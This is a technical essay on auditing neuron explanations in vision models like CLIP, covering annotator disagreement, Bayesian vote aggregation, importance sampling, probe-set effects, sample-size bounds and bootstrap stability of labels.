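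More careful raters also disagree less. On the test concepts, the three researchers agreed with each other much more than the paid raters did. This may be partly because the researchers had chosen the concepts and know ImageNet well. They still did not agree perfectly, even though they had picked these classes for being clear.

#### Missing knowledge

Missing knowledge is harder to correct by majority vote, because people from the same background tend to lack the same facts. Suppose one rater in twenty recognises the logo of a Ghanaian television network. Among nine raters, there is a 37% chance that at least one knows it, but that person will almost certainly be outvoted. Hiring more raters from the same background would only make the wrong answer look more reliable. The auditor needs someone who knows Ghanaian television, and has to give that person's label more weight than the others.

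The kappa from the test suggests that raters share some mistakes. If every rating had the same independent 23% chance of being wrong, kappa could not exceed 0.29, yet the paid raters reached 0.395. Either they tended to make mistakes on the same images, or they missed concepts that were present much more often than they saw ones that were absent. In both cases, the majority would be wrong on some images more often than the calculation for independent errors implies.

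The choice of raters can also affect which explanations seem best. *Beyond Top Activations* warns that a study with non-experts may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. In an audit of CLIP, non-experts might reliably confirm "flag" and "man in a suit" but reject correct labels for a politician or a phone company they have never heard of.

#### Unclear categories

Raters can also disagree because the category has no clear boundary, as with the lighthouse on the horizon. If 60% of raters count it, adding a thousand more would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't settle whether the lighthouse belongs in the category. The auditor has to decide, for instance by writing down that a lighthouse counts only if it is recognisable without zooming in.

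Some concepts in the main study hardly allowed a right answer. One of the automatic methods sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as an explanation, and raters had to select the images that contained it. The team gives such explanations as one reason for the low kappas, along with careless responses and ambiguity in the task. The values 0.191 and 0.274 therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates of how well people agree about sensible categories.

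Free descriptions avoid the yes-or-no boundary, but researchers must then decide which answers count as the same. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten neurons from the main CLIP model of Goh and colleagues, including the Trump neuron. Participants saw one image at a time and typed two nouns for the main object, person or text in it. Bocini accepted synonyms, plurals and small spelling mistakes when scoring the answers.

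For each neuron, Bocini combined images of its concept that activated it strongly with images generated to activate it as much as possible. Participants named the concept in 87% of the fire neuron's images but only 33% of the Australia neuron's. Someone who writes "beach" under a photo of an Australian beach has described it correctly but doesn't count as having recognised Australia. Low scores like this may therefore reflect the level of description people chose as much as any failure to understand the picture.

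#### Images with more than one reading

Sometimes annotators disagree because the picture is ambiguous, even though the category is clear. The "mental illness" neuron responds weakly to faces that look sad or stressed. A close-up of a person with closed eyes might show grief, prayer or tiredness, and Goh and colleagues caution that facial expressions don't reliably reveal what someone feels. Adding raters can show that people are split, but a majority vote discards that information. It is better to record the split, or to let raters answer that they can't tell.

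Bocini provides evidence that agreement depends on the image even when the raters stay the same. The 110 participants agreed well on ordinary photos, with an average score of 0.79, but poorly on generated images, with 0.21. These scores are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with the kappas above. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since nobody failed the attention checks and participants typically spent about ten seconds on each image. Nobody recognised Trump in the images generated for the Trump neuron, even though those images activated it more strongly than real photos did. An audit that fills its extreme bins with generated images would probably get much less reliable labels there than one that uses ordinary photos.

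Asking raters how sure they are helps distinguish ambiguity from misreading. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this for six vision transformers, including a version of CLIP, using units from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly, maps of where it is active in those images, and a generated picture. They then wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

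A language model turned the descriptions into vectors, and agreement was the average cosine similarity between descriptions of the same unit. It was 0.440 for CLIP and 0.519 for a network of the same size trained on labelled images. People seem to find CLIP's units harder to describe consistently, so auditors should be cautious about applying agreement figures from ImageNet networks to CLIP. But the comparison covers only strongly activating images, and CLIP's neurons may differ from these units.

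Colin and colleagues interpret low agreement with low confidence as a sign that a unit is ambiguous. If people are confident but their description doesn't fit the images, they have probably misread the unit. DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, had the highest average confidence of the six models (3.68) but the lowest agreement (0.433). In an audit, an annotator's certainty about a bin label is therefore weak evidence that others would choose the same one.

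Multiple-choice questions can hide misunderstandings. In a common test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it least, then pick which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which should have made the test almost impossible. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could rule out one answer without knowing what the unit responds to. Annotators who choose from a short list of categories may likewise agree on a name because the others fit even worse.

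### Weighing the votes

A majority vote treats two votes out of three the same way as three out of three, and ignores how rare the concept is. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. It starts from a prior, the probability before anyone has looked at the image, and updates it with each rating. If $\pi$ is the prior, $\eta$ the error rate, and $y$ of $m$ raters say yes, the result is

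$$P(\text{present}\mid y)=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}+(1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With an error rate of 23%, each yes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same number. For a prior of 5% and three raters, this gives:

| Raters who say yes | Probability that the concept is present | Majority vote |
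|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 66% | Present |
| 2 of 3 | 15% | Present |
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | Absent |
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | Absent |

When two of three raters say an image shows a rare concept, those two are more likely to be wrong than the third. Even if all three say yes, there is a one-in-three chance that they are wrong, and it would take five yeses in a row to make the concept more than 95% likely to be present. If 50 of 1,000 images really showed the concept, a majority vote of three would label about 171 as showing it. Adding up each image's probability of showing the concept would instead give 50 on average, if the prior and the error rate are right.

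The team used this method to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of a concept. Any prior between 2% and 20% worked about equally well for this, because a correlation doesn't change when all the probabilities rise or fall in proportion.

In an activation-range audit, the prior matters much more, because the plot shows the shares themselves. If an auditor used a 5% prior for every bin, the invented neuron's top bin, where 90% of images show lighthouses, would get a bar of only about 33%. The auditor would need a separate prior for each bin, and could estimate it from the bin's own ratings by reversing the formula for flattened bars. This takes more than the invented audit's 20 images per bin.

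The method also assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. When the team let the error rate vary from image to image, the results got slightly worse, perhaps because even nine ratings are too few to tell how difficult an image is. Bayes' rule also can't correct for knowledge that most raters lack. If only one rater in nine recognises the television logo, the formula treats that person's yes as a mistake.

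Paying for more raters per image leaves less money for images. The budget of about $2.16 per explanation bought 540 ratings, and in the test, 180 images with three raters each appeared to be among the best ways to use them. With smaller budgets, using more images and fewer raters per image worked better. An auditor with few labels per bin may therefore learn more by labeling twice as many images than by getting a second label for each one, though some images need at least two raters to measure agreement.

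### Choosing which images people see

Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one explanation would cost about $600. Most of those labels would add little, because most images barely activate the neuron and don't contain the concept. The correlation the team wanted is an average over all images:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation for image $i$, and $\bar c_i$ is the concept label, 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not, both standardised by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If a concept appears in 0.2% of images, an image with the concept and an activation 10 standard deviations above average contributes about 25,000 times as much to this sum as an image without the concept at 0.2 standard deviations. A random sample will usually miss the images that contribute most.

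The team therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images to text much as CLIP does, estimates whether each image contains the concept.
2. A program multiplies this estimate, after standardising it, by the standardised activation, and draws images with a probability proportional to the size of the product.
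3. To avoid relying entirely on SigLIP, the program makes 20% of its draws at random from the whole set.
4. People label the chosen images, and each image counts in inverse proportion to how much its chance of selection was raised.

This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian aggregation reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they reduced the study's cost from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

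The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The team measured this with a score called AUC, the chance that SigLIP rates a random image with the concept higher than one without it, so that 0.5 is guessing. With 180 images for each of 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons, the average relative error in the correlation was:

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Random images | Images chosen with SigLIP |
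|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

The method saves most when a model already recognises the concept almost perfectly, and almost nothing when the model's accuracy is near chance. An average saving measured on ImageNet classes may therefore overstate the saving for CLIP neurons that respond to religions, moods or regional television.

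Importance sampling is also possible without a second model. The team tried drawing images with probability proportional to the square of their standardised activation. This worked much better than random sampling, though not as well as using SigLIP. Equal-width activation bins also favour strong activations, and weighting the bins by size corrects for this bias. An audit with bins therefore already has some of the benefit of importance sampling, and its choice of images doesn't depend on what another model can recognise.

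To choose images with SigLIP, the auditor must start with a concept. If the auditor proposes "lighthouse", the program selects images that help test that name, and raters say only whether they see a lighthouse. If a dozen of the images showed tortoises, the raters would have no way to report it. The method is therefore better suited to checking a label after an audit than to finding the categories.

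### Letting a model do the rating

SigLIP can also replace the raters. Processing all 50,000 images takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and checking another explanation then takes almost no extra computing time. SigLIP's estimates alone had only about 15% more error than the main study's combination of SigLIP and human ratings. Human ratings alone would have matched SigLIP's accuracy only with about 800 ratings per explanation. The team recommends using SigLIP alone when there are fewer than 100 ratings per explanation. For 100 to 1,000 ratings, it recommends combining the two by using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior in Bayes' rule. Above 1,000, it found that human ratings alone work best.

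In the combined method, SigLIP's estimate can outweigh the raters' labels. Suppose SigLIP gives an image a 0.5% chance of showing a lighthouse, and three raters all see one. With a rater error rate of 23%, the combined probability of a lighthouse is still only 16%. That is sensible if the raters are clicking carelessly, but a serious problem if the lighthouse is small and SigLIP has missed it.

The results of the main study changed a lot with the prior, even though the human ratings stayed the same. For the vision transformer, the best method was a version of Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums that allows only one concept per neuron. Its explanations had an average correlation of 0.10 with the neurons' activations when the team used the same prior for every image, and 0.25 when it used SigLIP's estimates. CLIP-Dissect rose from 0.09 to 0.16. The best method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically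 significant only with SigLIP's estimates.

One explanation is that the better prior removed noise from the ratings, since noise lowers every correlation. But the winning method also used a SigLIP model to decide which concepts the images contain. If the model that helps write an explanation makes the same mistakes as the model that helps grade it, the explanation scores higher than it should. The method still came first when the team used human ratings without SigLIP, so shared mistakes can't account for its whole lead.

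This risk is greater in an audit of CLIP, because SigLIP also learned from images paired with text and may share CLIP's blind spots, such as confusing a pizza with the written word "pizza". Replacing SigLIP with CLIP as the guide for choosing images raised the error by only about 5%, and two newer models gave similar results. These results are reassuring for ImageNet classes, which all these models recognise well, but they are weak evidence about images that all the models misread.

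Colin and colleagues faced a similar problem because they used a CLIP model to score how well people's descriptions fit the images. They repeated the scoring with six other models that link images and text, and the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.94. The scores are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model, but all seven models could share a weakness.

An auditor who wants to use a model as the rater can first test it on a few hundred images that people have also labelled. A random sample would contain few difficult cases, so the test should deliberately include some, such as a dog with "pizza" written across it, a lighthouse a few pixels high, and a Ghanaian logo labelled by someone who knows it.

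## What changes when the images are resampled or replaced

A neuron's label can change when the images change, even if the concept names and annotators stay the same. Resampling means drawing new images from the same source, such as another million pictures from the same web collection, and it shows how much of the result is due to chance. Replacement means using images from a different source, and it shows how much the result depends on the kind of images.

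In the invented lighthouse audit, 12 of the 20 pictures from one bin showed a lighthouse. Another 20 from the same bin might include 10 or 14 pictures of lighthouses, and a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the proportion. If the auditor switched to photographs of city streets, the top bin might fill with church towers instead, and adding more street photographs would not change that.

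### One network, two sets of images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports an early controlled test of replacing the probe images. The test used the same network throughout, a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. One probe set had 19,733 images from Ade20K, and the other had 10,103 from Pascal, where people have also labelled objects and their parts.

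The team labelled neurons with Network Dissection, an early automatic method. It marks the image locations where a neuron's activation is in the top 0.5% for the probe set, then picks the concept whose human-drawn outlines overlap most with those locations. For 123 neurons, the best overlap reached the method's minimum of 0.04 with both image collections, Ade20K and Pascal. Of these neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with Ade20K and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 was labelled "tent" with Ade20K and "bus" with Pascal.

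A polysemantic neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for this and found that both concepts reached the minimum overlap for only 7 of the 69 neurons. The test can miss such neurons because a concept that is rare in a collection can't overlap much with a neuron's activations there. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the Ade20K images. If horses are similarly rare in Ade20K, a neuron could respond to every horse there and still fall below the minimum overlap.

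The two collections also use different names for objects. The label "autobus" in Ade20K corresponds to "bus" in Pascal, and some objects have a label in only one of them. The experiment therefore changed both the images and the names while keeping the network fixed. It also changed the cut-off for a strong activation, because the top 0.5% depends on which images are in the set.

Two other methods gave similarly unstable results. One predicts the network's output from the objects in a picture. For the class "hockey arena", the most important objects were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with Ade20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The other method, TCAV, looks for a direction in a layer's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. For 32 fairly common concepts, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine similarity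 below 0.1, although each recognised its concept well within its own collection. An auditor therefore can't treat either direction as the network's only one for a concept such as "rock". The low similarity doesn't prove that the network represents the concept in two ways, because many different directions can separate the same pictures.

The results may have changed because Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while Ade20K's show the whole room. To measure how well each collection covers what the network had learned, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions. The retrained version matched them on 76% of the Ade20K images and 64% of the Pascal images. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. For CLIP, that would mean captioned web images rather than Ade20K or Pascal.

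### Concepts that are hard to learn, and lists that are too long

A human-labelled image collection also limits which concepts an explanation can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether these concepts are simple enough to serve as explanations. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, toilets should be easier for it to learn than bathrooms.

Simple classifiers were trained on the features of another ResNet18 to recognise the concepts in Broden, which includes Ade20K and Pascal. Their median average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is, was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes the concepts were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). The gap was wider for birds, with 65.9% for species and 2.3% for their features.

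The comparison favours the scene classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a simple classifier and sometimes little more than ten example images. Using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. The result still suggests a useful check for an audit of CLIP. If a classifier that can use every neuron in a layer fails to recognise screen doors, a single neuron labelled "screen door" probably responds to something that often appears with them. The label is then likely to fail on images where the two don't appear together.

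The study also tested how many concepts people can handle by asking 100 of its 125 participants to mark which concepts on a list were present in a picture. With 8 concepts on the list, they found 72% of those present. This fell to 61% with 16 and 57% with 32, while the median time per picture rose from 17 to 46 seconds. In a separate question about how long explanations should be, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

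Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32 concepts. This limit is based more on how many concepts people will accept than on how many they can identify reliably, since participants already missed over a third of the concepts with a list of 16. An auditor who asks annotators to check every image against 32 concepts should expect bars that are too low, especially for small objects.

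### Replacing the images but keeping the names

Oikarinen and Weng provide a cleaner test of replacement with CLIP-Dissect, which names neurons by comparing their top images with a list of words. They labelled the output neurons of one ResNet-50, whose correct names are known, using the same 1,000 ImageNet class names each time and changing only the images.

| Probe set | Neurons given exactly the right name |
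|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, training images | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet, validation images | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet sets both have 50,000 images, so sample size can't explain the difference between them. Adding all of Broden to the ImageNet images hardly helped. The difference came from how closely the images resembled those the network was trained on. This is clearest for output neurons, because training ties each one to a single ImageNet class. A hidden neuron in CLIP has no such class, and nobody knows which images would suit it best.

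Changing the images can also change how often a neuron responds to things other than its label. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured this for a network trained on ten kinds of scene from Ade20K. It compared Google search images with 1,050 Ade20K images to which paid workers had added missing labels. The table gives the share of images without a concept that still activated the neuron labelled with that concept.

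| Neuron's label | Activation counted | Google images | Ade20K images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation (the strip dividing a road) | Any above 0 | 85% | 45% |
| Crosswalk | Any above 0 | 28% | 21% |
| Crosswalk | Above 20% of the neuron's maximum | 7% | 16% |
| Buffet | Above 20% of the neuron's maximum | 12% | 26% |

The crosswalk neuron looks more selective on Ade20K if the auditor counts every activation, but less selective if the auditor counts only stronger ones. Dalal and colleagues conclude that false activations are generally rarer on Ade20K. But their overall test included only concepts that had already passed a similar test individually, so it was bound to favour that conclusion.

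The 12% for buffets is the share of images without buffets that activate the neuron, but they also interpret it as the chance that the neuron is wrong when it signals a buffet. If 1 image in 100 showed a buffet and every one of those activated the neuron, about 92% of the images that activated it would still show something else. A new source of images can therefore lower a neuron's precision by making the concept rarer, even if the neuron responds to each kind of picture as before.

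The same problem occurs in text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT. The top sentences from one dataset seemed to share a simple concept, but those from other datasets suggested different concepts. The paper therefore distinguishes patterns that hold across a model's activations from patterns that hold only within one dataset.

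Comparing audits across image sets used to be difficult because few images had human labels. La Rosa and Gilpin reduce this problem by having a segmentation model outline whatever the user names, so an auditor can keep one list of names and change the images. On Ade20K, the model's outlines overlapped with the strongest activations in a ResNet18 about as much, on average, as human outlines did (0.079 and 0.070, respectively). The model may still make more mistakes on one image set than on another, so the auditor should check a sample of its outlines from each.

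In an activation-range audit of CLIP, the scale needs to stay fixed when the images are resampled or replaced. The plots show activation in standard deviations, and activations on a new set of images have a different standard deviation. If the auditor recalculates it, the bin at 10 standard deviations may cover different raw values in the two plots. Using the first set's standard deviation and bin edges for both plots avoids this.

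### A comparison in which the network changed too

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) repeated an earlier study of Ade20K scenes with a different collection, SUN2012. Both studies used concept induction, the search through Wikipedia categories, and confirmed names with the same 80% test on web images. The new study reports 32 confirmed neurons out of 64, compared with 19 in the earlier one.

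The SUN2012 study's counts are all higher than the Ade20K study's, but by less than the headline figures suggest, because those two figures count different things. In the Ade20K study, Dalal and colleagues confirmed names for 20 neurons, 19 of them distinct names. The 32 neurons in the SUN2012 study had 24 distinct names. After a further statistical test, 19 neurons remained for Ade20K and 29 for SUN2012.

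The difference can't be attributed to the images, because the networks also differed. The Ade20K study used a ResNet50V2 with 86% accuracy on its validation images, while the SUN2012 study used an InceptionV3 with 93%. Each network was trained on its own study's collection. Nine of the ten scene types were the same, but SUN2012 had snowy mountains where Ade20K had conference rooms. Seven of the 32 confirmed neurons have names related to snow and mountains, so this class could account for more than half of the 12-neuron gap.

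To separate these causes, the researchers would have to label both networks with both collections. The images would explain the difference if SUN2012 gave more confirmed names for each network, and the network would explain it if the InceptionV3 had more confirmed neurons whichever collection was used. Sen Sarma and colleagues show that concept induction can work on a second network and collection, but they do not show that a given neuron keeps its label when the images change.

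### How many images a label needs

Sampling noise is easier to analyse than a change of source. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng treat labelling a neuron as an optimisation problem. Given a neuron $f$, a list of concepts $C$ and a probe set $D$, the label is

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c;D)$$

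where $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ measures how well the concept fits the neuron's activations on the probe set. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both have this form but use different measures of fit.

Yan and colleagues compare an audit to machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human label that fits part of a network instead of a network that fits human labels. Like training, this search can overfit. The concept that scores highest out of a thousand may owe its lead to chance matches on a few images and fit new images less well.

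Their bound limits how far the measured fit can be from the true fit in the distribution that the images came from. For accuracy, precision or recall, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept on the list satisfies

$$\bigl|\widehat{\text{sim}}-\text{sim}\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of concepts and $n$ is the number of images the measure uses. Accuracy is the share of images where the neuron and the concept are both present or both absent, so it uses all images. Precision uses only images in the chosen activation range, and recall uses only images that contain the concept.

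With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the logarithm is about 10.6. The possible error is then:

| What the auditor measures | Images that count | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 50,000 images | 50,000 | 0.01 |
| Precision in one bin with 50 labelled images | 50 | 0.33 |
| Recall of a concept in 1 of every 1,000 images, using all 50,000 | 50 | 0.33 |

If a concept's bar reaches 90% in a bin with 50 images, the bound guarantees only that its true share is above 57%. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 2,100 labelled images in that bin. Under the same bound, the chosen concept's true fit can fall short of the best concept's by up to twice the error, or 0.65 with 50 images.

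The bound assumes the worst case, so the actual error is often smaller. If the auditor had chosen one name in advance, the bound for 50 images would be 0.19 instead of 0.33. An annotator who invents five categories after looking at the images doesn't get a bound close to 0.19, because they have in effect searched a much longer list, most of which they never wrote down.

Accuracy has the smallest error in the table, but it is a poor measure for rare concepts. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron is active for 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. The neuron responds to 90% of the images with the concept, which gives an accuracy of 95.08%. A concept that never appeared would score 95%. The difference of 0.08 percentage points is less than a tenth of the possible error on 50,000 images, so the two concepts could not be distinguished by accuracy.

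The rare concept also slowed the convergence of some other measures. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, recall and AUC (the chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it) converged much more slowly than precision. In another simulation, which selected the best of 1,000 concepts, the shortfall from the true best was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it took about four times as many images.

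Yan and colleagues also tried CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with probe sets of different sizes. It labeled one neuron "python" with 100 images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" with 50,000. The smallest set happened to give the same label as the largest, but only testing the larger sets could show that.

### Resampling with the bootstrap

Drawing and labelling new images is expensive. Yan and colleagues instead use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that approximates new draws by resampling the images the auditor already has.

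1. A program draws images at random from the probe set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. The labelling method names the neuron using this new set.
3. The program repeats both steps 100 times and counts how often each name wins.

In one test, 100 resamples added just 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time, because the network has to process the images only once. The paper compares CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on three image networks, none of which is CLIP.

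| Network | Average share of resamples won by the top name: CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection | Average number of names needed to cover 90% of resamples: CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 51% | 91% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 28% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be steadier because it uses the locations of objects in the image. That can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection was much less steady on ConvNeXt-Base. CLIP-Dissect's reliance on a neuron's top 100 images may also matter, because each resample leaves out about 37 of them. Any change of wording also counts as a disagreement, so a method that alternates between "sign" and "signage" looks unstable even though the two labels mean nearly the same thing.

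These figures provide a comparison for the earlier replacement test, which included no resampling. If the top name wins 79% of resamples on average, two resamples should disagree at most about 37% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels for 49% or 56% of neurons, depending on the count, not counting changes to near-synonyms. Sampling noise therefore probably explains some of the changes, but not all. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ.

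Resampling can change results more than replacement does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits, small parts of a language model that are meant to account for how it performs a task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 between circuits found from bootstrap resamples, 0.79 with new datasets of the same general kind and 0.80 with reworded prompts.

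The new datasets and reworded prompts may have been too similar to the originals to count as a real change of source. The averages also cover different tasks, because only two of the three had reworded prompts. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute every changed label to a new source. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. No one has established a similar threshold for neuron labels.

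An activation-range audit can use the bootstrap without new labels. The auditor resamples the labelled images within each bin and redraws the plot each time. For the lighthouse bin with 12 of 20, most resamples would give a bar between 40% and 80%. The bin edges should stay fixed, because otherwise every resample that left out the most activating image would have a shorter range and different bins.

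### What the guarantee assumes

Yan and colleagues also use the bootstrap to produce a set of likely concepts instead of a single name. Their program adds names to the set, starting with the one chosen most often, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 resamples. Under certain assumptions, a theorem gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept.

The bound and the theorem both assume images drawn independently from the distribution the auditor cares about. A web collection full of duplicates contains less information than its size suggests, and images from a Google search are not a random sample of CLIP's training data. The random draws within a bin come closer to this condition, but only for images from that bin and that source. A random sample of holiday photos does not help an auditor who wants to know how CLIP behaves on medical scans.

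The theorem also requires the right concept to be on the list. If "lighthouse" is missing, the set may contain "tower", "harbour" and "coast", and more resamples will only make the program more consistent in choosing among them. For a polysemantic neuron, it isn't clear which single concept would be the right one.

The right concept must also fit better than every other concept by a clear margin. With 1,000 concepts and a 5% chance of error, the bound guarantees the right choice from 50 images only if the margin is at least 0.65. Real margins can be far smaller. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the winning overlaps ranged from about 0.04 to 0.28, and a concept's margin can't exceed its overlap. "Dog" and "Border collie" may have nearly the same overlap with a neuron that responds mostly to collies.

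The least realistic assumption is that the 100 resamples are independent trials, since they all come from the same images. The set leaves out the right concept only if at least 95 resamples choose a wrong name. If the resamples were independent and each was wrong half the time, the chance of this would be less than one in a billion billion. But suppose 5% of possible probe sets contain, by chance, enough misleading images to put a wrong name well ahead. An auditor who draws one of these sets will see the wrong name win nearly every resample, so the chance of being misled is close to 5%, however many times the program resamples.

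The printed formula has a separate problem. Let $K$ be the number of resamples, $k$ the number won by names in the set and $p$ the chance that one trial is wrong. The theorem gives the minimum probability as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1}\binom{K}{i}p^i(1-p)^{K-i}$$

For $K=100$ and $p=0.01$, the guarantee is 99.7% when the names in the set won 95 resamples, but only 37% when they won 99. When they won all 100, the sum has no terms and the guarantee is zero. More agreement should not weaken the guarantee. The proof in the appendix ends with a different formula, with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped. Counting errors directly gives a sum that runs up to $k-1$ and grows with agreement, but it still relies on independent trials. The bootstrap counts are still useful for describing how much the label varies, but an auditor should not report them as the probability that the label is right.

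### Why a stable label can still be wrong

A bootstrap resample draws only from the original images. If none of the 20 labelled pictures in a bin shows a lighthouse, no resample will contain one either. Every estimate will then be 0%, and the bootstrap will show no uncertainty, even though the true share in that bin could be as high as about 14%.

Resampling a probe set doesn't make up for images missing from its source. When the invented audit used images without lighthouses, the neuron looked like a seaside neuron. Almost every resample would give the same result, and so would a new, larger sample from the same source. Similarly, if a CLIP-based filter has removed most images about gay rights from a web collection, resampling that collection won't show how strongly such images inhibit the Trump neuron.

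Resampling also repeats any mistakes in the labels. If the annotator does not recognise a Ghanaian television logo, the image is labelled "text" in every resample that includes it. If CLIP supplies the labels and labels the written word "pizza" as a pizza, the error recurs in all 100 resamples. The bound doesn't cover such errors either, because it compares the neuron with the labels as given.

An auditor who finds a stable label can try a different image source while keeping the network, names, annotators and bin edges the same. If the label changes, comparing the images should show why. For example, if a neuron is labeled "pool table" in one collection and "horse" in the other, the auditor could collect pictures of both from a third source, including pool tables in unusual settings and horses without riders. If both activate the neuron strongly, it probably responds to both, and each collection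 revealed only one. If neither activates it strongly, the neuron may respond to something that surrounds pool tables in one collection and horses in the other, such as people standing around them.

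## Why finding nothing does not show that a concept is absent

If an auditor labels 100 images for a CLIP neuron and none of them shows an accordion, the auditor cannot conclude from these labels that the neuron ignores accordions, let alone that CLIP never learned to recognise them.

### From the labels to the model

The auditor could make any of four claims, and each needs something that the labels don't supply.

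| Claim | What the auditor has to add to the line above |
|---|---|
| No labelled image showed an accordion. | The annotator would have recognised an accordion and had a name for it. |
| This neuron does not respond to accordions. | If it did, at least one accordion would have been among the labelled images. |
| No single neuron in CLIP responds to accordions. | Equally thorough audits of all the other neurons would also find nothing. |
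| CLIP does not encode accordions. | CLIP can encode a concept only by giving it a neuron of its own. |

The claim about this neuron fails if the probe set has no accordions, or if the draw from the bins misses them. Checking the claim about all neurons would take about a million labels, because the layer has roughly 2,560 neurons and each would need about 400 labels, as the "Ghana" neuron did. Even then, if every audit used the same probe set and it contained no accordions, all of the audits would miss them.

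The claim about the whole model also depends on what "encode" means. Here, a model encodes a concept if some fixed calculation on its internal values can separate images with the concept from images without it, including new images. By this definition, CLIP could encode accordions even if no neuron responds mainly to them.

### Two models that give the same audit

Suppose the probe set contains no accordions. Let $f(x)$ be the activation of a lighthouse neuron for image $x$, and imagine a second model in which the same neuron computes

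$$g(x)=f(x)+10\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 if the image shows an accordion and 0 if it doesn't. For every probe image $h$ is 0, so the two neurons have exactly the same activations. The same images fall in the same bins, and the annotator gives them the same labels. Yet an accordion raises the second neuron's activation by 10 standard deviations and has no such effect on the first.

An auditor who relies only on these activations must report the same thing about both neurons, and will be wrong about one of them. A larger probe set settles the matter only if it includes accordions, and the argument then applies to whatever is still missing. For any image $x^*$ outside the probe set, an auditor could not distinguish $f$ from

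$$g(x)=f(x)+10\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lVert x-x^*\rVert}{r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the distance from $x^*$ to the nearest probe image. This neuron matches $f$ on the whole probe set but responds 10 standard deviations more strongly to $x^*$.

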